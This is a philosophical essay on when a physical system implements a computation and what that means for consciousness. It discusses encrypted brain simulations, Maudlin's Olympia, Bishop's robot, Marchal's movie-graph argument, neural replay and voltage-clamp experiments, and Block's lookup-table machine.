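Encryption also hides repetition. The counter is in state 00 at steps 0 and 4, but the stored numbers differ. A commenter on *homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* argues that this would make an encrypted brain very hard to understand, because an investigator normally relies on noticing when a brain returns to a similar state and seeing what it perceives and does. If the brain's surroundings are simulated under the same encryption, its perceptions and actions are hidden too.

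If a program inside the encryption could signal to the observer, for instance through the timing of its operations, the encryption scheme would be insecure. Aaronson gave this answer in *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* when a reader suggested such signaling. The server in the example does the same additions at the same times whatever the bits are.

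An observer can also guess keys. In the toy example, the key 97 turns the stored numbers into 00, 01, 00, 10, 11. A two-bit automaton without inputs could not produce this sequence, because 00 is followed once by 01 and once by 10. But the key 103 gives 11, 10, 01, 00, 11, which is a countdown. The run has only ten decoded bits, so a false key can easily produce a sensible sequence.

With a longer record, such accidents become extremely unlikely. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so it can turn a given ciphertext into at most 2²⁵⁶ different texts. If the decoded record is a million bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible texts, and almost none of them can be produced by any key. jessicata argues similarly that almost all short keys would produce noise, but does not know whether someone could deliberately encrypt two minds at once, each with its own key. Unless someone had done this,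 an observer who found a key that gave a long, coherent computation would have strong evidence that the machine was running it, though finding such a key for a one-time pad would be no evidence at all.

### Minds inside the encryption

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson discusses a puzzle from Andy Drucker, who asked what would happen if someone encrypted a simulation of a human brain and hid the only key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer would seem to be turning random strings into other random strings.

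Resch sees a difficulty whether or not the simulation is conscious. If it is, it must have access to its own thoughts without having the key, and if it isn't, it behaves exactly like a mind without being one. The first difficulty may be less serious than it sounds, because the parts of an encrypted brain could respond to one another as x and y do in the encrypted counter, where x responds correctly to y although nothing in the server uses the key.

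jessicata argues that the simulation is probably conscious, starting from the assumption that an ordinary digital computer could be:

1. If the key is beside the computer, the encryption is only another layer of software, like a program that imitates one computer on another.
2. Moving the key a centimetre further away should make no difference, and many such moves can take it a light-year away.
3. Destroying a key that far away should make no difference either, because the computer's consciousness should not depend on distant events that cannot affect it.

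Vanessa Kosoy reaches the opposite conclusion in a comment on Aaronson's post. On her theory, the universe runs a program only if physical history would have been different if the program's output had been different. She judges this using the simulated person's own knowledge of physics and mathematics. Without the key, that person cannot predict how different outputs would change the computer's encrypted states, so the program does not count as running and the person should expect to experience nothing. Her theory makes the facts about a computation depend on what someone knows, unlike a causal account such as Chalmers's.

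In his talk, Aaronson considers another way to deny that the simulation is conscious. Perhaps a conscious system must continually amplify microscopic events into large-scale records that nobody can reverse. Those events would not be encrypted, so they would leak information, and a fully encrypted brain might be impossible. Aaronson does not claim to know that this is correct, but he recommends it for further thought because it would solve several other puzzles.

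In Daniel Gottesman's example, which Aaronson retells in his later post, Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the secret key. She uploads her brain to a computer, encrypts the simulation with the public key and has it read the emails. If the simulation is conscious, Alice now knows what the emails say, but she cannot get the information out without breaking the encryption. Gottesman used the example to show that such a trick should not count as a new kind of computing power. To an outsider, it is an ordinary computation, and Aaronson regards what Alice experiences as a question for the philosophy of mind.

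In jessicata's view, an encrypted mind also has consequences for physics. Someone who knew the complete physical state of the universe could not feasibly compute what the mind believed, although the mind itself would know. To explain this, jessicata considers three possibilities. Facts about minds might not be efficiently computable even from everything that is real, reality might have more computing power than physics does, or reality might contain information that physics leaves out. Finding the first the least intuitive, jessicata concludes that one of the other two is probably true, which would make strict physicalism false.

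J Bostock, a commenter, finds the first explanation the most intuitive and sees no reason why a brain's physical state should make its contents easy to compute. Another commenter compares the case to a rainbow. The state of the air and light determines how a rainbow looks, even if calculating its appearance from every particle would take too long. jessicata answers that no one has shown this calculation to be hard in the way that breaking encryption is, and that a person's access to their own beliefs suggests some process has already computed them.

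That process could be the encrypted program itself. The argument already assumes that each physical state corresponds to exactly one mental state. To show that something beyond physics exists, it must also assume that anything real is easy to calculate from a complete description of the world. The server's stored numbers give a reason to doubt this, because 6,318 leaves an even remainder when divided by 101 whether or not anyone can discover that 101 is the key.

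## Whether unused parts of a machine matter: Maudlin's argument

Most accounts that exclude Putnam's rock require a system to have the right counterfactuals. In a real machine, those counterfactuals depend on particular parts, some of which may do nothing on a given run. For example, if someone presses 0 four times on the brass counter, the pawl never moves and the wheel stays at A. If the maker had removed the pawl beforehand, the wheel would still have stayed at A, but the box would no longer have contained a counter.

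This matters to computational functionalists, though hardly to someone who only wants to count. Functionalists think that the program a machine runs can settle whether it is conscious, but it seems strange that a motionless pawl could affect what a machine feels. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, used this oddity to argue against their view. As *Computation, consciousness, and "computation and consciousness"* (2018) points out, he assumes that suitable restrictions on counterfactuals are enough to stop rocks from running every computation, so he does not rely on a triviality argument.

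### How Olympia works

Maudlin asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He supposes that any machine running a certain program on certain data has a toothache. A clockwork Turing machine called Klara runs this program. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing a 1 when full and a 0 when empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float and writes by filling or draining it.

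Maudlin changes the layout of the troughs without changing the program. He places them from left to right in the order Klara visits them on this run, and gives her a map of the changes. Where the run returns to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough further along and joins the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same bit.

He then replaces Klara with an arm that travels from left to right. The arm strikes rods that unplug the troughs Klara would have drained, and a hose on the arm fills the ones Klara would have filled. Barriers keep the water out of the rest. A short run might look like this, with a pipe joining the fourth trough to the first:

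| Trough | Water when the arm arrives | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full | Empties it |
| 2 | Full | Leaves it |
| 3 | Empty | Fills it |
| 4 (joined to 1) | Empty | Fills it |

The arm makes the same changes as Klara in the same order, and its positions can stand for the states Klara would have passed through. But the arm would do the same things whatever the troughs held. Maudlin concludes that the arm alone runs no interesting program. At most it computes a constant function, which gives the same output for every input.

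To restore the missing counterfactuals, he adds a float to each trough. A latch holds the float at the level the water should have when the arm arrives. The fourth float needs its latch because that trough is full at the start and should be empty when the arm arrives. A complete copy of Klara stands beside each trough, in the state Klara would have reached at that step. A block of wood, connected to the float by a chain, jams the copy's gears. One more copy waits at the end to continue the program after the arm has finished, so this run needs five copies.

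When the arm reaches a trough, it releases the latch. On the expected data, the float is already at the right level and does not move. If the machine had started with the second trough empty, the second float would have dropped and pulled out the block. The copy of Klara there would have taken over from the correct state, and another chain would have stopped the arm.

Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. Its state is that of whichever copy is running or, if none is, the state that goes with the arm's position. So defined, Olympia follows the program on every possible tape. (Both names come from E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*, in which Olympia is an automaton.)

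### Where the premises conflict

The argument has four premises:

1. **Activity.** What a system experiences during a period depends only on its physical activity during that period.
2. **Counterfactuals.** A system runs a program only if it would also have followed the program on other data.
3. **Sufficiency.** Any system that runs the right program on the right data has the experience in question.
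4. **Necessity.** A system has an experience only if it is performing some nontrivial computation.

According to the activity premise, the experience cannot differ unless the activity does. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience. Maudlin finds it natural because experiences happen at particular times. Someone can have a toothache at 12:05, and stimulating part of a brain produces an experience at the time of the stimulation.

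When Olympia runs on the expected data, it could also have handled other data correctly, so it is running the program and has a toothache. Suppose someone then resets the troughs, unhooks the chains and starts the machine again. The arm moves as it did before, and the copies of Klara again stand still. Since the activity is the same, Olympia should have a toothache again. But the machine can no longer respond differently to different data, so it performs no nontrivial computation and cannot have a toothache.

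The contradiction depends on the necessity premise. Without it, a functionalist could accept that the disconnected arm also has a toothache. Maudlin thinks a functionalist who accepted this would abandon the idea that minds come from complex computation.

Maudlin argues that unhooking the chains doesn't change Olympia's physical activity, and he compares it to removing pins that the ball in a pinball machine never comes near. Removing them changes where the ball would have gone after a different push, but it takes the same path for the same physical reasons. He also describes smaller changes to Olympia. A thin piece of metal could hang between the gears of each copy of Klara without touching them, positioned to jam the copy if its wooden block ever came out. Or the chains could slowly rust until they would snap if pulled. On the computational view, Olympia's toothache would end once the chains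 became that weak, although nothing in the machine would move differently.

Maudlin applies the same reasoning to people. Suppose two complete recordings of a brain show the same neurons firing in the same pattern, but between the recordings someone cut a connection that carried no signal during either recording. Researchers would infer that the person had the same experience both times. Maudlin says a computationalist has to allow that the person might have been conscious only the first time.

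Campero and colleagues report Colin Klein's related point that anaesthetics presumably work by stopping neurons that would otherwise have fired, not by affecting neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is good evidence that activity matters to consciousness, but weaker evidence that nothing else does, because anaesthetics change both the activity and the counterfactuals.

### Deleting a robot's unused branches

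Olympia is so odd that people may distrust their intuitions about it. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) starts from an ordinary program. Bishop observes that once the input is fixed, a machine's table reduces to a single sequence of states. For instance, at the first step of the run on 1101, the counter's rule is to go to B on a 1 and stay in A on a 0, and someone could replace that rule with "go to B". After similar changes to the other three steps, the machine would pass through A, B, C, C, A whichever keys were pressed.

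Bishop imagines a robot, R1, whose program reproduces the detailed organisation of a conscious system. R1 faces a red square and keeps reporting its colour. Someone deletes, one by one, the branches of the program that R1 does not take on this input, until only a fixed sequence of states remains. R1 is then equivalent to a second robot, R2, which gets its states from an arbitrary physical process through Putnam's mapping.

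If counterfactuals matter to experience, R1's experience of red must fade or disappear at some point during the deletions. But each deletion removes only instructions the robot was never going to carry out. Bishop finds it implausible that this could change the experience, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. If R1 is conscious, every open physical system is too, and he takes this as a reason to reject functionalism.

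Chalmers objects that R2 is insensitive to its input, like a clockwork toy. Bishop replies that a fault could make R1 insensitive too. If the connection from its camera broke and left the image of a red square in memory, R1 would report red whatever stood in front of it. Its program would still work normally on the stored image, so Bishop thinks R1's experience would not change, much as a person might hallucinate red.

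However, the broken camera is only a loose parallel to the deletions. It cuts the program off from the outside world, but the program still depends on its memory. If the stored image had been blue, the robot would have said "blue". The deletions remove that dependence too. Bishop's argument therefore has to rest on the claim that unused branches cannot matter, which is Maudlin's activity premise applied to a program.

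Bishop also draws a broader conclusion than Maudlin. Maudlin allows that a silicon brain, or one made of water pipes, might be conscious if its parts acted on one another in the right way. He argues only that a theory of consciousness must consider which causal connections are active, as well as which program the system runs. Even if unused branches don't matter, the active connections between R1's states might still matter, and a rock need not have them.

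### Separating the program from the run

In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle replied that Maudlin's reasoning would also rule out a computational theory of multiplication. Suppose a machine made of water tanks can multiply any two numbers, but people only give it pairs that include a zero. It only empties tanks, and the parts it needs for other pairs stay idle. If those parts were removed, its activity would be the same, but it would no longer be running a multiplication program.

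Hardcastle thinks Maudlin has confused an algorithm with a particular run. Multiplying two particular numbers depends only on what the machine does now, while running a multiplication program also depends on what it would do with other numbers. Similarly, she says, having a particular experience depends only on present activity, but being a conscious system requires the whole program. On her view, the bare arm therefore has the toothache without being a conscious system. She accepts that if the wind blew the leaves in her garden into a pattern matching her brain state on waking, the leaves would have her experience for a moment.

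Hardcastle's position is consistent because it gives up the necessity premise for single experiences, but then the program no longer explains why the arm has a toothache. Also, if a momentary match is enough, someone could use a mapping like Putnam's to find the same match in almost any pile of leaves, and Hardcastle can't appeal to counterfactuals to exclude it. Multiplication isn't a close parallel to pain, because many people think that pain depends only on present activity, but few think this about running a multiplication program.

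### Dispositions, and Bartlett's answer

Klein's dispositional account weakens the premise about counterfactuals. On this account, a machine computes when its parts exercise their dispositions, so it can run a program on some inputs without the equipment to handle the others. The metal hanging between Klara's gears is then like foam around a glass, which leaves the glass just as fragile. A functionalist can keep the activity premise, because the computing depends only on the parts that act.

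Gary Bartlett argued in 2012 that this does not save computational theories of experience. He thinks a system must be sensitive to its inputs to count as computing, because otherwise rocks and pails of water would compute too. He argues that Klein cannot both exclude such objects and let experience depend on activity alone.

The counter illustrates how hard it is to do both. After Bishop's deletions, it goes through the right states on 1101, but pressing its keys has no effect. Klein could exclude this machine because its activity differs from that of a real counter, in which the pressed key makes the pawl push the wheel. On the input 0000, though, the pawl does not move in the real counter either, so a wheel that is ready to turn and one that has seized up differ only in what would have happened if someone had pressed 1.

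### Denying that Olympia runs the program

Some critics accept what Maudlin says about ordinary machines but deny that Olympia is one. Standish (2016) writes in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* that Klein has argued that Olympia is a kind of oracle machine, one that can get answers from a source instead of working them out. The designer had to run Klara first to find out which troughs the arm should fill. If consciousness requires an ordinary Turing machine, Olympia may not qualify even with its chains attached.

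*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* proposes the more general rule that a counterfactual counts only if the part responsible for it also helps produce the present state. A memory register that a program reads and writes at every step satisfies this rule, but a dormant backup does not. The paper names Olympia's arm as the idle part, but in Maudlin's construction the arm does nearly all the moving and the copies of Klara are idle. With that corrected, the rule excludes the copies, so Olympia does not have the organisation that the program requires.

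Anderson and Piccinini's condition on information would probably exclude Olympia too. If Klara is in the same state at two different steps, the arm's position still shows which step it is, so its position carries more information than the state it stands for.

All these replies help less with the cut connection in the brain, because a brain is not an oracle machine and its active neurons drive one another. They also have trouble with ordinary machines that have idle parts. On the input 0000, a rule that counts only active parts would leave out the counter's pawl, the part that makes it a counter. A functionalist could say that one idle connection makes too little difference to matter, but Bishop's argument removes unused parts one at a time until none are left.

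### Denying that activity alone settles consciousness

In *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, Jacques Mallah rejects the activity premise, pointing out that motionless parts still obey the laws of physics. A jammed gear stays still because the forces on it cancel, and it would move if they did not. He thinks consciousness could plausibly depend on if-then relationships and feedback loops, even when they involve parts that happen not to move. Maudlin's readers therefore have to weigh Maudlin's intuition against Mallah's.

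Mallah also makes the consequences of rejecting the premise less extreme. Suppose an outside monitor would force a computer back onto a fixed sequence of states if it deviated, but never has to intervene. The computer is physically identical to a normal one, but it would have behaved wrongly in other circumstances. Mallah treats the monitor's actions as inputs to the computer and leaves the monitor out of the mapping. The computer then implements a slightly different computation, which might well support the same experience.

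In *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), Mallah had drawn a similar distinction between a computer that "derails" on the wrong input and a system that only replays the right activity. A counter that jams when someone presses the wrong key still checks the key at every step, while the counter with Bishop's deletions moves on without checking. By Mallah's standard, only the jamming counter still implements an interesting computation.

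Mallah answers Bishop with a thought experiment about a partial brain. Someone removes a brain's components one by one and supplies the remaining part with exactly the signals that the missing components would have sent. The remaining part behaves just as it would have in the whole brain, so it cannot register any change. But eventually no brain is left, so the person's consciousness must have diminished along the way. Mallah concludes that experience can fade without the person being able to notice.

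This removes one reason for thinking that R1's experience must stay the same, namely that the robot keeps sincerely reporting red. It does not address Bishop's other reason. Removing pieces of a brain reduces its total activity, so someone who accepts the activity premise can agree that consciousness fades in Mallah's case and still deny that it fades when a programmer deletes unused code. Mallah accepts that his argument also weakens a common defense of functionalism. Many functionalists imagine surgeons replacing neurons with silicon chips one at a time, and assume that the person would notice if experience faded.

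Maudlin thinks this silicon example gives functionalists another reason to keep the activity premise. People find the example convincing because the chips preserve the pattern of activity. If a piece of metal that touches nothing could end a toothache, he asks, why should anyone be confident that the pain would continue after every neuron was replaced with a chip?

Standish describes another way out that relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. On this interpretation, events that do not happen here happen in other branches of the universe, so the copies of Klara run there and are not really inert. This preserves the link between experience and activity only by counting activity in other branches, so it does not help anyone who thinks there is a single world.

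None of these replies refutes the activity premise. The ordinary evidence for it comes from stimulating brains, recording them and putting people to sleep, and in all these cases activity and counterfactuals change together. To separate the two, a test would have to change only an idle part, and by design this would leave the person's behaviour and reports unchanged.

### What a record of activity leaves out

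Someone with no view on consciousness can drop every premise except the one about counterfactuals. That premise implies that two machines can do exactly the same thing while running different programs, as with the nine tables that fit the counter's run on 1101.

The difference between two such machines is still physical. Olympia with sound chains and Olympia with rusted ones differ in the strength of the metal, even while the arm is moving. Maudlin says the pinball machine's counterfactuals depend on its entire physical state, including pins that the ball never reaches. Two machines can therefore differ in what they compute because their present physical states differ, even if the same things are happening in both.

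Maudlin thinks some functionalists may accept that intelligence could depend on idle parts, since intelligence seems more like a capacity than a toothache does. He is still uncomfortable with this, because Olympia could then solve a problem intelligently and later solve it stupidly with the same movements, after someone slid a few pieces of metal into place.

An observer who recorded every movement in Olympia would get the same record whether or not the chains were attached. If the arm filled a trough that a program leaves empty, the record would rule out that program. But it could not establish that the machine would have followed the right program on other data. For that, the observer would need to examine the parts that did not move. A photograph would show the metal hanging between the gears, but it might not show how far the rust had gone. Pulling a chain would show whether it holds,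 but it would also release a copy of Klara and stop the arm. The observer would therefore have to wait until the run was over, and the chain might have rusted further by then.

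## Recordings, replays and lookup tables

The arm of Maudlin's Olympia repeats a run that someone has already worked out, and simpler devices can do the same. Suppose someone films the brass wheel while a friend presses 1, 1, 0 and 1. The wheel goes through A, B, C, C, A, and the lamp is on only at the start and the end.

A recording is what a projector shows when it plays the film afterwards. The pictured wheel goes through the same positions in the same order, but the picture of B does not cause the picture of C. In a replay, a motor attached to the original wheel turns it to the filmed angles at the filmed times. The wheel goes through its original states and the lamp comes on when it should, but the motor now does what the pawl did.

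A lookup table replaces the wheel with a list of every string of key presses and the lamp's final state for each. The entry for 1101 is "on" and the entry for 1100 is "off". Strings of up to four symbols need 31 entries, and strings of up to twenty need more than two million. The table always gives the right answer, but looking up 1101 does not go through B and C.

### Playing back the frames

On the simple mapping account, the film runs the counter if pictures of keys count as inputs. The first and last frames map to A, the second to B and the other two to C, and every change agrees with the counter's table. On a causal account, the film does not run the counter, because the projector would have shown the picture of C even if someone had painted over the picture of B. The film does not run it on a dispositional account either, because a picture of B has no tendency to become a picture of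 C when someone presses 1. The projector's own reliable structure is only that of a clock.

Few people would think a film has a mind. Campero and colleagues repeat Klein's analogy of a videotape of someone's life, which goes through the same states as the life without realising a computation, let alone a mind. People are less sure when the recording plays on the computer that made it. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, a forum post, imagines a mind and its surroundings simulated as a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update by one simple rule. In one run, the computer calculates each frame from the previous one. In another, it loads stored frames from a disk at the same speed, so its memory holds the same numbers for the same lengths of time.

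The post's author tentatively thinks the mind would be conscious both times. But if so, it is unclear why anyone needs to load the frames, since they are all on the disk already, or why each frame could not be on its own disk in a different galaxy. The author has no clear intuition about a disk that nobody reads.

A causal account draws the line earlier, between calculating frames and loading them. If someone changes one memory cell during the first run, the change can spread to neighbouring cells in the next frame. In the second run, the next frame overwrites the change. The post considers an answer of this kind and raises the concern that someone could also store the state of every transistor during the calculation and play that back. But this would be a more detailed recording, and changing one of the stored transistor states would not affect the next frame either.

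### Marchal's filmed graph

Bruno Marchal used a film in 1988 to argue that computationalism, the idea that minds are computational processes, conflicts with materialism. Standish describes this movie-graph argument roughly as follows:

1. A network of artificial neurons sits in a glass plate. The neurons signal to one another with light, and the running network is conscious.
2. A camera films the network during an experience.
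3. Someone cuts the links between the neurons, part by part, and projects the film back onto the plate. The light from the film excites each neuron as the missing signals would have done.
4. The plate now has no causal effect, so someone can take it away and leave only the film and projector.
5. The light no longer does anything either, so someone can switch it off. The film still moves through the projector.
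6. Motion is relative, so a film moving past an observer is equivalent to an observer moving past a film. Whether there is an experience would then depend on whether anyone is moving relative to a strip of film.

Marchal finds this absurd and concludes that the experience belongs to the original computation, not to physical activity at a particular time and place.

The third step turns a computer into a replay, and the fourth turns the replay into a recording. On the simple mapping account, the same computation runs throughout. On a causal account, it stops at the third step, because a change in one neuron no longer affects the others. A dispositional account gives the same result, because each neuron can still respond to light but none can pass a signal on. The fourth step is doubtful even for someone who thinks that only activity matters, because the disconnected neurons are still active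 while the film shines on them, and removing the plate removes the activity that the experience was supposed to depend on.

Standish traces the conflict to a simpler case. One program applies AND to two registers and another applies OR. If both registers happen to hold the same value, the two programs go through identical states, although they would have differed on other values. Materialism, as Standish defines it, implies that the two runs have the same experience, if any. Computationalism implies that programs with the same counterfactuals have the same experience, but leaves open whether programs with different counterfactuals can too. So the contradiction also depends on the judgement that a mere replay is too simple to be conscious.

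Standish also points out that the film has to be recorded during an earlier, conscious run. Replaying it does not change the experience that occurred during that run. Marchal avoids this difficulty by asking only whether an experience occurs at the time and place of the replay.

Standish concludes that the two views conflict only if there is a single universe, too small to run enough of Marchal's "universal dovetailer", a program that runs all possible programs by taking a step of one, then a step of another, and so on. In a large enough multiverse, the alternatives happen physically somewhere, which is also how Standish answers Maudlin. Few materialists will want to escape the argument this way, because every possible human experience would then occur and, as Standish accepts, the underlying hardware would explain nothing about what anyone observes.

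### Replaying a brain into itself

Neuroscientists can already replay signals into living cells on a small scale. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, cite an experiment on the giant synapse of a squid. Researchers recorded a voltage pulse in one cell and forced the same pulse on it again, and the next cell responded almost exactly as before. Their thought experiment extends this to a human brain. A participant presses a button when she sees a green light, while equipment records every action potential, the pulse with which a neuron signals, in every neuron. They begin with the hypothesis that this firing causes her experience, and then change the brain in three steps:

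1. **Replay.** An electrode forces each neuron through its recorded voltages and overrides whatever the other neurons send it. The replay also drives the motor neurons, so the participant presses the button again.
2. **Disconnection.** Light closes modified receptors at every synapse, so no neuron can influence another. The electrodes keep the firing the same.
3. **Removal.** Surgeons cut out the visual cortex, keep it alive and continue the replay in both pieces. Repeated cuts eventually leave single neurons scattered far apart.

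After each step, the reader has to decide whether the participant still sees green. A reader who says no after the first step has rejected the hypothesis that firing causes consciousness, because the firing has not changed. Saying yes makes it hard to say no later, because the electrodes had already made the synapses irrelevant to the firing. The reader must therefore either accept that a scattered brain can be conscious or give up the hypothesis.

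Gidon and colleagues use the steps to test theories of consciousness. They find nothing in several leading theories that rules out a conscious scattered brain. One of these is global workspace theory, according to which a brain becomes conscious of information by broadcasting it widely. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field imply that experience changes at the third step, when the field changes shape. Integrated information theory (IIT), which measures consciousness by how a system's parts can affect one another, implies that experience disappears at the first step.

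Accounts of implementation divide in a similar way. On the simple mapping account, the brain runs the same computation even when its neurons are scattered. On a causal account, the computation stops at the first step, when electrodes replace neurons as the cause of each firing. Klein's dispositional account gives the same answer, because it holds that a system computes only when it exercises the relevant dispositions. The neurons remain disposed to respond to one another until someone closes the synapses, but they do not exercise those dispositions during the replay.

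Gidon and colleagues leave the answer to the reader, but they ask why replaying activity should affect a brain differently from other organs. If someone replayed the activity of every muscle cell in a heart, the heart would still pump blood, although its cells no longer influenced one another. A stomach treated the same way would still digest food.

The comparison works only if consciousness is more like pumping than counting, which functionalists deny. Pumping and winding depend only on how things move, whereas counting also depends on what the movement responds to. If a motor turns the brass wheel through A, B, C, C, A, the wheel can still wind string as well as before, but it is no longer counting, because its position does not depend on the keys.

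Electrodes in the visual cortex already let some blind people see shapes and colours. According to the paper, if it matters to the experience that neurons influence one another, then controlling more and more of them should at some point diminish the experience instead of improving it. This would be difficult to confirm by asking the patient, because a complete replay in the visual cortex would send the rest of the brain the same signals, and so produce the same report, whether or not the patient saw anything.

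### A clamp that never has to act

In *Does neural computation feel like something?*, Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) simulated a brain of five neurons, *a* to *e*, arranged in a ring. Each neuron receives signals from the three before it, and *a* and *b* also have one input node each. Green light turns on both nodes and makes all five neurons fire. Red light turns on only the node for *b* and blue light only the node for *a*, and in each case only the neuron connected to that node fires. They recorded every neuron's voltage under green light and then played the recordings back.

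A replay can be feedforward or feedback. A feedforward replay overwrites the neurons' voltages regardless of what the neurons are doing, as in the 2022 thought experiment. A feedback replay uses a voltage clamp, a standard laboratory device that compares a neuron's voltage with a target and injects current only when the two differ. The equivalent on the brass counter would be a motor that runs only when the wheel departs from the filmed angles.

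With the clamp set to the green recording, the neurons behaved identically under every light, but the amount of work the clamp did depended on the light.

| Light | Clamp | Current from the clamp | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | None | All five |
| None | On | Replaces the input to *a* and *b* | All five |
| Red | On | Replaces the input to *a* only | All five |
| Green | On | None | All five |

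The first and last rows describe the same activity, and in both the neurons make one another fire. The only difference is in what would have happened under another light. With the clamp off, red light would have made only *b* fire, and with the clamp on, all five would have fired anyway. Gidon and colleagues therefore call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that if experience depends on the computation, switching on the clamp must alter or even abolish it, although the clamp does nothing to the brain. (They do not think that five neurons are conscious, and invite readers to substitute any larger network they like.)

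This is a laboratory version of the metal that Maudlin puts between the gears. Unlike Olympia's arm, the five neurons compute their own response under green light.

The simple mapping account implies that the clamp makes no difference under green light. So does a dispositional account, because the neurons exercise their usual dispositions and the clamp never intervenes, like foam around a glass that nobody drops. On a causal account, whether the clamp matters depends on where the system ends. If the clamp is part of the system, a change in one neuron would not spread, so the counterfactuals that the account requires are false. If the clamp's current is an outside input, which is how Mallah treats a similar monitor, the network still follows its whole table, and this input happens to be zero.

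Gidon and colleagues anticipate the objection that the clamp is external. They reply that anyone can show the organisation has changed by presenting a red light, and they recast the case as a Turing machine whose rules include the replay. But the red light shows only that the network and clamp together do not respond to colour, which does not settle whether the experience should belong to the two together or to the network alone. They also say that a person's computation stays the same when they wear glasses that turn all light green, because the glasses act on the input. If the boundary is drawn as Mallah draws it, the clamp acts on an input too.

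IIT also implies that the clamp reduces consciousness. Gidon and colleagues do not count this against IIT, because it is a theory of what a system is, not of what it does. Campero and colleagues cite IIT, in which inactive parts also matter, as evidence that not everyone shares the intuition that only actual activity matters.

The paper concludes that its result challenges the idea that consciousness arises from computation, in machines or in brains. It suggests that the counterfactuals that matter may be "natural" ones, built into the brain's physical structure, which nobody can erase without changing the brain. It also warns that people are more likely to see consciousness in machines that lack it than to miss it in machines that have it, but the clamp does not directly support this warning. If the argument works, it counts against any theory that says a brain is conscious because of what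 it computes, but it does not show which physical systems are conscious.

### Block's machine

A lookup table reproduces a system's answers instead of its activity. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block used one to argue against the view that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever people say is intelligent. In his example, programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. Each time the person types another sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far and types the next sentence from one of them. The machine could converse sensibly for an hour, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every clever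 remark in advance.

If the questioner may type any 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 50,000, the table needs 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Block counts only meaningful sentences and roughly estimates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. He argues that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

Stuart Shieber accepts the logic but thinks it matters little for testing real machines. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), he argues that a conversation can give statistical proof that a machine is not just consulting a table, given very weak limits on its size. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he calculates how long a conversation such a table could cover. At 200 words a minute and 5 bits a word, speech carries about 16.7 bits a second, so the number of possible conversations doubles almost 17 times a second.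 A memory of *N* bits therefore runs out after log₂(*N*)/16.7 seconds.

Shieber imagines a memory with a radius of 6.9 billion light years that stores one bit in every cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across. A lookup table filling it would cover 37 seconds of conversation, and making the radius ten times larger would add only 0.6 seconds. Signals from most of this memory would arrive too late to be useful, which reduces the time to 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile and a terabit in every cubic centimetre would cover less than 6 seconds. Any machine of ordinary size that keeps up a sensible conversation for an hour must therefore be producing its replies in some other way.

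Other critics dispute Block's reasoning about the table itself. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, reveals its lack of intelligence. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) proposes rules for a fair version of the argument, including one that bars sentient beings from creating the table by acting out the replies. This rule makes Block's verdict harder to reach, because the verdict relies on crediting the programmers with whatever the machine says.

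That a table implements the counter is hard to deny. A machine that looks up the whole string afresh each time has no state resembling B, but Block also describes a version that arranges the conversations as a tree and keeps track of its place in it. In a tree for the counter, that place records every key press so far, as the paper tape did for the three-notch wheel. The tree is therefore another of Chalmers's input memories, and on his definition for automata without components it implements both the three-state and the six-state counter, for strings up to its maximum length. It also implements both on the simple mapping account, and probably on a dispositional account, since the machine exercises a disposition at every move.

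Anderson and Piccinini's condition on information excludes the tree, because each point in it carries more information than the counter's state. The tree is also wasteful, since the counter's own table handles strings of any length with six entries. Compression is central to *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025), which describes replacing a language model with a simpler network that gives the same answers, and then replacing that network with a lookup table. The paper argues that a theory of consciousness must rest on something lost in these replacements, and that the only substantial thing lost in the second replacement is compression.

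### Telling the copies from the original

Someone who can only listen from outside the box may hear a projector or a motor instead of the pawl. Whoever controls the box could also play recorded clicks through a loudspeaker, just as a chip's operator could supply old power readings.

A camera inside the box would expose the film and the lookup table, because neither has a wheel. The replay does have one, so the camera would have to show more than the wheel to expose it. A wider view would reveal a motor that turns the wheel all the time, but a motor that only corrects errors would not move as long as someone pressed 1101. The observer would have to push the wheel out of place to see whether the motor pushed it back, or know enough about the motor to predict whether it would.

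*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* illustrates what interventions add with a small machine that has two registers, *x* and *y*, and displays *x*. At each step, *x* takes the old value of *y*, and *y* becomes the old *x* XOR the input. If an observer sets *y* to 1, *x* becomes 1 at the next step. A lookup table with the same outputs has no part that plays the role of *y*, so the observer has nothing to set.

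An "unfolded" copy, with separate gates for *x* and *y* at every step, is harder to detect. Setting one of its *y* gates has the same later effects as setting *y* briefly in the original. The observer can tell the two apart by holding *y* at 1 for the whole run, which takes one intervention on the original but a separate one for every step of the copy.

An observer who can press the keys and see the lamp can detect a recording or a replay without opening the box. If they press 1100, the real counter ends with its lamp off, but the film and both kinds of motor end with it on. The lookup table gives the right answer for every string it contains, so the observer has to use longer ones. A table for all strings of up to 100 symbols has about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. At one bit per entry and Shieber's terabit per cubic centimetre, it would fill roughly 2,500 cubic kilometres. If a suitcase-sized box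 keeps giving the right answer to strings of that length, chosen at random after it was sealed, it almost certainly contains something more compact than a table.

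## Inferring a machine from its behaviour, with and without test inputs

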